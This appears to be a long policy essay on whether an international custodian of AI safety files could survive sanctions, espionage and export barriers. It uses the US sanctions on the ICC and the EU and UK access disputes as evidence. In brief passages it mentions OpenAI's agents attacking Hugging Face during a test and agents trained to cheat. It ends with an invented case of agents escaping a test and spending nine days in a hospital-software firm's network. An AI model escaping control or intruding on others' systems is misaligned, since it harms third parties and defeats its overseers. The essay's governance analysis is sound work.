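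Names may be the most dangerous information to leak. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020. Iran suspected then, and still suspects, that the killers learned about some of them through international inspectors, but it has never proved this. AI researchers face nothing comparable at present, but a foreign intelligence service or a blackmailer would value a list of the people who run a laboratory's security, and a leaked name can't be fixed the way a security flaw can. The OPCW's practice of storing information without identifying the plant could apply to people, so that an incident file referred to "the engineer on call" and only the developer kept the key linking roles to names.

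Old incident logs hardly resemble a target list once the vendors have fixed the flaws. The nuclear precedent is most discouraging for a full inspectorate like the "IAEA for AI" that some people propose, because it would keep current weaknesses, building layouts and staff names in one archive and would have to report its suspicions to governments. A custodian that accepted only closed incident files would hold much less information that an enemy could use in an attack, although the files might still contain plenty that lawyers could use in legal cases.

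## Can a powerful state coerce the body from outside?

A custodian with a loyal host and discreet staff would still need companies to provide banking, insurance and software, and a government with power over those companies can make them stop. The International Criminal Court in The Hague is the best case to study, because it has nearly every legal protection that an AI custodian could ask for. Its 125 member states must respect its immunity, its judges have the same privileges as heads of embassies, and Dutch police need its consent to enter the premises. Since February 2025 the US government has put pressure on the court's staff, suppliers and member states, without trying to enter the building.

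### What a sanctions listing does

The ICC tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and it can prosecute a citizen of any country for a crime on a member state's territory. The United States signed the court's treaty but never ratified it. *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that American officials argue no international court can try the citizens of a state that hasn't consented, and that they worry about American soldiers serving in member states. The dispute became much worse in November 2024, when the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

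On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203 under a statute that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, the emergency is the court's pursuit of "protected persons", meaning Americans and the citizens or lawful residents of allies that haven't accepted the court's jurisdiction. The State Department can sanction anyone who works on such a case or gives a sanctioned person money, goods or technical help.

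OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, then adds the person to a public list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. The entry for the court's president, Tomoko Akane, in OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026) includes her date of birth and passport number, so that banks anywhere can check whether she is a customer. American companies must freeze any property of hers that they hold. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave anyone with ongoing business with her 30 days to end it, and required them to pay whatever they owed her into a frozen account. The order also bars sanctioned officials and their close family from entering the United States, and lets the State Department extend the ban to any other employee of the court.

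The sanctions have effects far beyond the United States. taz's *US-Sanktionen gegen IStGH* reports that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge who helped approve the warrant for Netanyahu, lost the use of his bank accounts, credit cards and email, and that American companies such as Amazon, PayPal and Airbnb deleted his accounts. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* reports that banks in the Netherlands and Canada cancelled the credit cards of a Canadian judge, Kimberly Prost. Dutch and Canadian law did not require this, but Visa and Mastercard are American, and a foreign bank that helps a sanctioned person may lose access to the dollar.

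| Date | Whom the United States sanctioned |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | The prosecutor, Karim Khan |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges |
| 20 August 2025 | Two more judges and both deputy prosecutors |
| 4 September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups that had helped the court |
| 18 December 2025 | Two more judges |
| 18 August 2026 | Akane and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself |

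By August 2026 the list included nine of the court's 18 judges, according to Qazinform's *US sanctions Japanese head of International Criminal Court*.

The sanctions on the three Palestinian groups matter most for an AI custodian because those groups had only supplied the court with information. An AI custodian would similarly depend on information from outside testers, victims of incidents and whistleblowers, and a government could sanction them without acting against the custodian itself.

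Even a treaty that the United States has joined wouldn't necessarily stop it from imposing sanctions. In 1970 it joined the UN's 1946 Convention, which gives the UN's outside experts immunity from legal process. It still sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the UN's independent expert on the Palestinian territories, in July 2025. The US government can argue that freezing her assets isn't legal process. An AI treaty should therefore specifically forbid its members from sanctioning the custodian, its staff or the people who send it information.

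### The prosecutor's email

The best-known episode concerns Khan's email account. In May 2025, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled it. Microsoft responded the following month.

| | Associated Press | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Khan's account | Microsoft cancelled his email address, and he moved to Proton Mail | It was in contact with the court throughout a process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official |
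| The court as a whole | The sanctions had badly disrupted its work, and some outside organisations no longer cooperated with it | At no point did Microsoft stop or suspend its services to the court |

The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Microsoft denied cutting off the court but confirmed that Khan lost access to its services. Microsoft did not specify whether it or the court's own technicians removed him. The court had a motive to remove him, because everyone else might have lost their email if it had kept a sanctioned user.

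Who removed the account makes little difference to a custodian. If the United States sanctioned the custodian's director, an American email company could keep serving everyone else, and the custodian might have to exclude the director to keep the service. Losing an account doesn't mean that someone has read it, and neither the Associated Press nor Microsoft suggested that the US government had seen Khan's messages.

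### Replacing American software

Email was the smaller part of the court's dependence on American technology. OTPLink, a website that Khan's office introduced in 2023 for witnesses and organisations to submit photographs, videos and documents, relied on Microsoft's cloud. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, warned of the risk to the court's digital evidence and AI tools in *Artificial Sanctions* (2025), less than three weeks after the order. An evidence system is much harder to replace than a word processor because it has to record who handled each file, and a defence lawyer can use any gap in that record to challenge the evidence.

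In October 2025 the court announced that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German government-owned company. Because openDesk is open source, the court can keep using the code even if its supplier withdraws. By 25 September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software to prepare for further sanctions, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

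The court was lucky with the timing. The United States first sanctioned one person and waited 20 months to sanction the institution, which was two weeks after the report that the court no longer used Microsoft's software. A custodian that started with American software and learned it was being sanctioned only on the day the sanctions took effect would have no time to switch to other software.

### The sanctions on the court itself

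US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the sanctions of 9 October 2026 with the words "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC", as EJIL: Talk! quotes him. The United States froze the court's property within US jurisdiction and forbade Americans to provide the court with funds, goods or services. Americans who break the order face up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million, according to Truthout's *As Trump Sabotages the ICC With Sanctions*, which strongly opposes the sanctions.

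The same day, the Treasury issued four licences that permit some dealings to continue. National Law Review describes their terms. Licence 13 covers salaries, rent, insurance and contributions from member states, but expires on 7 April 2027. Licence 14 covers telecommunications, office software, data storage and related cloud services, and has no expiry date. The other two allow pension payments and the care of nine named detainees. None permits dealings with the judges and prosecutors whom the United States has sanctioned individually.

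Peter Harrell, a sanctions specialist at Georgetown University, told Cybernews that he reads licence 14 as an attempt to avoid giving Europeans another reason to abandon American technology. That seems right, since the US government has little to gain if the court moves its data to a German company. But the licence shouldn't reassure a custodian, because the Treasury can withdraw it. Even while it is in force, any files the custodian keeps with an American company remain within reach of the CLOUD Act.

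The State Department has said it may adjust Licence 13's deadline depending on whether member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The United States is therefore putting much of its pressure on the 125 governments that pay for the court and can amend its treaty.

### What the pressure has achieved

American pressure has made ordinary business difficult for the International Criminal Court. The court has ended its relationship with the French insurer Axa, which does business in the United States, according to The Week's *America's war on the ICC*. ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided the court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts for fear of sanctions, according to *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), on the Russian technology site CNews. That report appeared on 21 September, more than two weeks before the United States sanctioned the court, so if the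 report is right, ProcoliX left before any American rule required it to.

The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, told Politico that uncertainty has spread to groups that help victims in Ukraine and Uganda, according to UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*. ETV Bharat's *US Sanctions ICC Chief Tomoko Akane Of Japan* (2026) reports that, after an American campaign urging members to withdraw, Chad and Venezuela announced that they will leave the court. Venezuela's government has sided with Washington since American forces captured its former president, so its departure may be weak evidence of how sanctions affect other countries.

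The United States has not got what it asked for. In July 2025 Reed Rubinstein, an American official, told the court's member states that every investigation and warrant against the United States and Israel had to end. At the end of November 2026 Netanyahu was still wanted, and the trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, was opening on schedule. Akane has said that the judges will not accept pressure over how they interpret the law (Turan, 2026, *US sanctions International Criminal Court's president, official*). But one would expect her to say that, and nobody outside the court can know whether prosecutors now avoid cases they would have opened in 2024.

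The member states look less firm than the judges. They met in The Hague on 30 November to discuss how to delay or soften the sanctions. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), citing Reuters interviews with diplomats, reports that some members would consider exempting soldiers on international missions, including American ones. Several diplomats thought that members could clarify when the court may prosecute serving leaders of countries that haven't joined, but expected no blanket immunity for those countries' citizens. Amending a court's treaty is slow and the judges can't do it, whereas a custodian's governing board could probably change its access rules in an afternoon.

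There is no public evidence that the sanctions led to the disclosure of any ICC files. This is only weak evidence that none were disclosed, because an order to a cloud company can be secret, but the American demands also suggest that the United States wasn't seeking files. It wants the court to stop doing something, and sanctions suit that purpose because the court can comply by doing less. An AI custodian might well face a demand for a document instead. The United States could offer to lift sanctions in return for one incident file, and a board choosing between handing it over and closing would find it hard to refuse. The ICC's experience doesn't show whether the board would give in.

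A custodian would at least give the United States less reason to act than the ICC does, because it wouldn't arrest anyone or claim authority over American soldiers. It might still cause a crisis by refusing to release a file after a lethal attack, or by warning China about a flaw that American intelligence was using. Thorne, interviewed in *The US administration may see the ICC as an institutional pilot* (Anderson 2026), suspects that Washington is testing a method on the court that it could use against other institutions. He may be right, but the United States has quarrelled with the court for more than twenty years, and that would explain the sanctions without any wider plan.

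### Stealing the files

A government that wants to read the files has a better method than sanctions.

| Target | What happened | What the intruders obtained |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW, April 2018 | Four Russian military intelligence officers tried to break into its Wi-Fi from a car parked beside its headquarters | Probably nothing, because Dutch intelligence stopped them |
| ICRC, November 2021 to January 2022 | Hackers entered through a software flaw and stayed for 70 days | Access to personal data on more than 515,000 people |
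| ICC, September 2023 | Hackers entered its network for the purpose of espionage, according to the court | Not public |
| ICC, June 2025 | Another targeted attack, which the court says it contained | Not public |

The four Russian officers landed in Amsterdam on 10 April 2018 with diplomatic passports, and three days later the Dutch found an antenna and hacking equipment in the boot of their hired car. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The Dutch sent the men back to Moscow without putting them on trial. The officers had also planned to travel to Switzerland, apparently to target a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. An attacker who can't get into a custodian's headquarters can likewise try others that hold copies of its information, which might include an AI security institute or a small firm that tests models.

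The OPCW was safe that week because its host's competent counterintelligence service was watching the Russians. This is a reason, separate from neutrality or immunity, to prefer the Netherlands or Switzerland to a friendlier country with weaker police.

The records stolen from the ICRC came from its service for reuniting families separated by war and disaster, to which at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had contributed. The hackers got in on 9 November 2021 through a flaw in password management software. The software's maker had already published a fix, but the ICRC hadn't installed it. The hackers then posed as legitimate users, so they could read the data even though the ICRC had encrypted it. The servers belonged to a company in Switzerland. The ICRC never said who was responsible, and it found no sign that anyone had published or sold the records.

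A Russian intelligence officer posing as a Brazilian also tried to start an internship at the ICC. The Dutch announced in June 2022 that they had turned him away. In May 2024 the Guardian, with the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that Israeli agencies had spent almost a decade intercepting the calls, messages and emails of the court's officials. Israel denied the allegation. If the report is accurate, a government learned about confidential investigations without issuing an order to anyone.

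Hackers are known to have broken into the systems of both the ICRC and the ICC, but no subpoena or sanction is publicly known to have produced a document from either body's own archive. The ICC has not said what the intruders took in 2023 or 2025, and it may not know.

### How well the defences work

The ICC's new software is its most successful defence, because no American company can switch it off. Moving away from Microsoft may weaken the court's security, though. Large American cloud companies employ thousands of security staff, while a small organisation that runs its own servers must find and fix every flaw itself, which the ICRC failed to do. Still, the court was using Microsoft's products when hackers got into its network in 2023 and 2025, so it isn't clear that the court gave up much protection.

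Non-American suppliers help only if they don't depend on the United States. The court lost both Axa, which is French, and ProcoliX, which is Dutch. A foreign company can be liable for causing an American bank to break sanctions rules just by sending a payment through it. The company can also be sanctioned itself for giving the court material support. The safest suppliers are small local firms with no American customers or investors, but they may have little money and weak security.

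The court has done the same with its finances. According to UNN, it no longer relies on the dollar or American banks, and now banks only with the few institutions willing to process its payments without American links. This works as long as those banks keep processing the payments. Zavala Giler wants the European Commission to tell companies what their obligations are. He argues that if the court can't make payments in euros within Europe, Europe's financial sovereignty is in question.

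The court also paid salaries several months in advance when it feared that it might lose its bank accounts. This protects staff against a sudden freeze and gives the organisation time to find another bank, but does nothing more. It would suit a custodian with a few dozen employees, which could keep two years' wages in reserve. Governments would have to pay their contributions early, which they don't often do.

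The EU could also use its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions it lists. Belgium has called for EU blocking measures, but by late October 2026 the EU hadn't extended the statute to the ICC sanctions, and the Commission preferred to talk to Washington. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has stressed that European companies should keep serving the court, according to UA.News' *Netherlands and EU partners work to protect ICC independence*.

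Experience with Iran suggests the statute would help only a little. The EU updated it in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear deal, but large companies such as Total left Iran anyway, since a fine in Europe worried them less than losing the American market. France, Germany and Britain also set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. The court's needs are much smaller than Iran's, and a European bank might take more risks for a court in The Hague than for Tehran. The statute would mainly help companies that already want to refuse American demands, by giving them a legal reason to do so.

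Lawsuits in the United States have had some success. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates, finding that it probably violated their freedom of speech. Four rights groups brought another case in New York in August 2026. Rulings like the one in Maine protect Americans who want to help the ICC, but they don't protect its bank account. An AI custodian could benefit more than the ICC has, because American researchers who wanted to send it their findings could make the same free speech argument.

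### How long a custodian could last

The answer depends on what the custodian does. An archive of text files and logs needs little computing power. It could run open-source software on its own machines, keep spare parts, and hold its money in a Swiss or European bank with few American ties. Most server processors are American designs, but machines it already owned would keep working after sanctions. With two years of reserves, it could probably continue for several years if somebody competent kept its software up to date.

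A body that investigated incidents would struggle within months if the United States cut off its access to chips. To rerun the model involved in an incident, it would need many advanced AI chips, nearly all of which are American designs. The United States could block it from renting them through a cloud company or importing them. Even the generous licence 14 doesn't permit exports that American law otherwise controls. The jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose has the same weakness, since it would need a steady supply of chips and specialists.

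Sanctions would also force the custodian's American staff to resign, obtain a licence or risk prison, and many people who understand frontier models are American. The ICC's American employees can draw their salaries under licence 13 until April 2027. A custodian could limit the damage by ensuring that no American was the only person who knew how a system worked, and by never letting one person hold a complete encryption key. But it could not easily replace an expert on a particular company's safeguards.

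Travel restrictions would hurt a custodian more than they hurt the ICC. The court's investigators mostly work in places such as Ukraine and Uganda, while a custodian's investigators would want to visit San Francisco. The US State Department could keep them out by refusing visas, without imposing sanctions.

The most serious loss would be new files. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent company are American, so sanctions on the custodian would forbid them to provide it with services. The emergency statute exempts the exchange of some informational materials, and a lawyer could argue that an incident file qualifies, but a developer would be unlikely to risk 20-year sentences to test that argument. The ICC can still try suspects from Libya or the Philippines without American cooperation, but a custodian gets most of its value from a few companies that the US government can order to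 stop dealing with it. The custodian could keep the files it already had, but would have to rely on public reports to learn about new incidents.

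## Will governments let the information leave home?

A government can keep files from a foreign holder without sanctions by telling its own companies not to send them. The White House did something close to this to Britain in September 2026 and reversed course within weeks. Meanwhile, American developers were sending safety documents to the European Union, whose archives no member state may search, and press reports mention no objection from Washington. Neither Britain nor the EU is an international custodian, but these two cases are the best available evidence on whether AI safety information could reach one.

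### Seventeen days without British testers

UK AISI produces much of its safety information itself by testing models before their release. By October 2025 it had tested over 30 in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The institute has no legal power to demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). A government that withholds a model therefore prevents the institute from producing any test results on it, which keeps information from leaving more effectively than guarding a document.

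| Date in 2026 | What Washington did | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export-control order from the Commerce Department |
| 25 June (first report) | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved | Request |
| 24 September (first report) | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them | Request |
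| 11 October (first report) | Dropped the September request | No published document |

The June order was the harshest of these measures. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that it covered foreign governments, companies and individuals, and that Anthropic cut off all its customers in response. According to New Statesman (2026), the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. AISI had already had access to both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before their release. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with checks on users' nationality, while Mythos 5 went only to approved organisations, according to SC Media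 UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) mentions no legal order behind the request. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

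It isn't clear when the restriction began. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only, and AISI missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to the White House request, but the Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that Anthropic gave no explanation. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the reports name as having missed British testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

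If the official was right that the policy covered every frontier model, the test of Astra suggests that American agencies got access first and the British second, still before the public. The policy would then be more of a delay than a ban. But no report confirms that the agencies had finished with Astra before AISI received it, and officials sometimes describe a new policy as an old one.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. By then, AISI had gone 40 days without Mythos 5.1.

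Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister who had lobbied for the reversal, confirmed it the next day. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He published no terms. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

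On 1 December, AISI reported that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network. The test took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The institute said that the models' abilities probably exceed what it has shared, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). So it seems to hold sensitive knowledge about American models that it doesn't publish. The newspaper doesn't specify whether AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

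Early access can also come long after a company starts using a model. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November, AISI's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release. The business site Inc. Russia reports that the letter drew on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies were giving a foreign government information about their own research soon after the dispute over models.

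The dispute was over the right to run models, and none of the reports says the White House asked developers to stop sending documents abroad. A custodian that stored only closed incident files would ask for much less than AISI does. But AISI lost access without warning, even though Britain is a close ally of the United States and the institute works with the American government. A custodian that also served China would start with far less goodwill.

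### What developers send to Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest existing thing to a treaty-protected holder of AI safety information. The EU's archives are inviolable, as the Court of Justice confirmed in the Commission's case against Slovenia, and this protection covers the AI Office because it is part of the Commission. The rule binds the EU's 27 member states, but not the United States or China.

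The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, as Arab 48 explains. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these extra duties.

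A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a company gives the AI Office its general plan for managing severe risks, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the European market. The company must also report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code.

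Together, the Act and the Code cover all five kinds of AI safety information, though the AI Office may receive only a summary of logs that the developer holds in full. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. If that is right, an American developer has already sent a foreign, treaty-protected body a report on the incident that Alabama is investigating.

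Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. The authorities may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary", and must secure it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a thief can find, but it also makes the AI Office a poor archive, because researchers comparing incidents over ten years might find the oldest files gone.

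The article's confidentiality rules don't stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, and they don't override duties to provide information under a member state's criminal law. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. Similar wording could let an AI custodian warn Barbados about a rogue agent.

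EU law also lets citizens ask the institutions for documents. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. An applicant, such as a journalist, can challenge a refusal in the EU's courts. Inviolability prevents national police and prosecutors from seizing a file, but it doesn't exempt the institution from its own transparency rules.

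The AI Office can also punish companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain models for evaluation, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It may interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). A whistleblower might welcome this, but other staff have a reason to write less if their records could be used to punish the company.

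### The August requests

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The analysis dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so they must have gone out earlier.

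Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent its requests to the two American companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

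Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It applies to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a company could argue that no product was involved. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the narrower reading prevailed, the EU would lose its legal claim to the files a custodian would most want.

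The reports on the requests describe no response from the American government. Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September, and in August 2025 he had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. This makes the apparent silence notable, but officials may have complained in private, or may have cared little because the US government could get the same documents from the companies.

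Washington has been much stricter about giving the EU access to models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it days later under the American export order. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Bloomberg report that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still had no access to Mythos 5.1 after its release.

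The Commission can now order a developer to provide a model, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission's evaluators may also examine source code. No public case has tested this power against an American refusal. If the Commission demanded Mythos 5.1 while the US government forbade its export, Anthropic would almost certainly obey the American order and risk a European fine rather than an American prosecution.

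### Export rules and secrecy laws

American export law covers information as well as goods. If the Commerce Department controls an item, a company may also need a licence to export the "technology" for it, meaning the information necessary to develop, produce or use it. In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, but that May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The order of June 2026 showed that the department could quickly impose new controls on a particular company.

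A log of what an agent did to someone else's server probably isn't technology for making a model, but a description of the training method that taught the agent to cheat might be. Under the rule on "deemed exports", a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen in San Francisco has exported it to her country. Export controls could therefore still apply when foreign inspectors read files on a developer's premises, even though reading them there avoids many other problems. The order on Mythos applied the same logic to Anthropic's foreign staff.

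American rules on hacking tools contain a more helpful precedent. They exempt technical information that people exchange to fix a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack, if it goes to someone responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair. A custodian could plausibly use such an exemption if it helped vendors patch flaws, but not if it only stored descriptions of them.

Under the executive order that governs most American secrets, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. This normally excludes a developer's own test results, apart from special cases such as nuclear weapons data, but includes results from government tests. In May 2026 the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic worked under updated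 ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). As the US government does more of the testing itself, it can lawfully keep more of the results secret.

Chinese law is stricter about foreign authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without government approval. The authorities can fine a company up to five million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business. Since the AI Office enforces a law, its requests to Chinese developers probably fall under the article. A custodian with no enforcement role would have a good argument that the article doesn't apply.

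It would still face other Chinese rules. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. A file on how a model helped attack a power grid would be an obvious candidate. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, and in 2020 it added some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation. That catalogue matters more for safeguard designs and training methods than for incident reports. Beijing's order to undo the sale of Manus suggests that moving a company's headquarters to Singapore wouldn't exempt its technology from these rules.

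| Information | American barrier | Chinese barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Log of a closed incident | Probably none, unless it reveals how to build a controlled model | Approval if a foreign enforcement body asks; perhaps a security assessment |
| Unpatched flaw | Possibly a licence, with an exemption for people who coordinate the repair | The same, and a rule of 2021 forbids giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker |
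| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Classification if the government produced them; possibly a licence | Security assessment if officials treat them as important data |
| Safeguard design or training method | Licence if it counts as controlled technology | Licence if the catalogue lists it |
| The model itself | Licence if the Commerce Department requires one | Licence if the catalogue covers its technology |

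European judges don't always let companies withhold information because of foreign secrecy laws. In 2024 the European Commission raided the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded emails that the company kept on servers in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over could break Chinese law. That August the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. The Commission could insist because Nuctech had offices and customers in Europe. An archive in Geneva would have no similar leverage over a Chinese developer, so it would need the Chinese government's consent.

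### What the institutes tell one another

The AI security institutes already have an international network. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, and Britain now coordinates it. China isn't a member. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download.

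With a model of this kind, institutes can share everything without a developer's permission, so the exercises provide little evidence about sharing secrets. British and American testers went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports. That was a bilateral arrangement between allies, and each developer had agreed to it. There is no public evidence that the network passes confidential incident files or test results among all its members.

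The network has done better at sharing tools. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. This would indirectly help a future custodian, because test results are easier to compare when they come from the same software. But using Inspect doesn't oblige an institute to submit its results to a custodian.

American cooperation may be shrinking. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other government agencies, but that it was unclear whether it could still share its findings with the public. If it published less, foreign institutes would presumably find it harder to learn from its work. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two more years is "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats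 its lead in AI as a security asset.

### Do states block or bargain?

One reading of this record is that governments block what they can't control. In support of this, the United States lifted the June restrictions after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access, according to a summary in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By August the government was approving lists of partners who could use the strongest models, although it called the programme optional. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that this gave the government authority over distribution without legislation.

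The other reading is that governments bargain and then give permission. Britain failed in June and succeeded in October, and the main known difference is its ministers' political effort. No published American condition explains the reversal. McBride's warning also looks premature, because AISI was testing OpenAI's newest models again by December.

The bargaining reading fits October better, though a new reporting requirement complicates it. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models. The White House may have found it easier to let the British test early once it expected to receive the incident reports itself. The timing could be a coincidence, but together with the end of the June controls it suggests that Washington cares most about seeing the information first and being able to stop its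 flow at short notice.

Many files could still be useful to a custodian that received them after the US government did. An incident record loses little value if it arrives a month after the government has read it, provided that officials haven't removed the embarrassing parts. A warning about an active attack loses nearly all its value in that month. Test results on an unreleased model fall in between, since they are most useful before the model's release.

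The European record suggests that market power matters too. Developers answer the AI Office because they want to sell in Europe, where fines can reach 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain has an institute whose tests developers value and a prime minister who can raise the matter with Trump. A private foundation in Geneva would have neither. If governments founded the custodian by treaty, they could make deposits a condition of selling models in their countries, and American developers would then have a commercial reason to ask Washington for permission.

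China's behaviour is much harder to judge. Chinese companies received the Commission's requests, but the Commission hasn't disclosed which ones replied or what they sent. No dispute like the British one is publicly known to involve China, perhaps because Beijing has no such access to withdraw. No foreign institute is known to have regular early access to unreleased Chinese models.

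## One incident file under five custody arrangements

If the US government lets an American developer send its safety files abroad, how much protection the files gain depends on who receives them and who requests them. The case below is invented, including its company and evaluator.

During a test at Larkfield, a developer in California, AI agents escape and spend nine days in the network of a firm that makes hospital software. Larkfield's file contains the logs from those nine days and a description of a flaw the agents found in a widely used file-transfer program. The program's maker needs six weeks to fix the flaw. An outside evaluator from London spends a week interviewing Larkfield's staff, and one engineer tells the evaluator she had asked her manager to stop the test. The evaluator's contract lets her take her notes home, and Larkfield never sees them.

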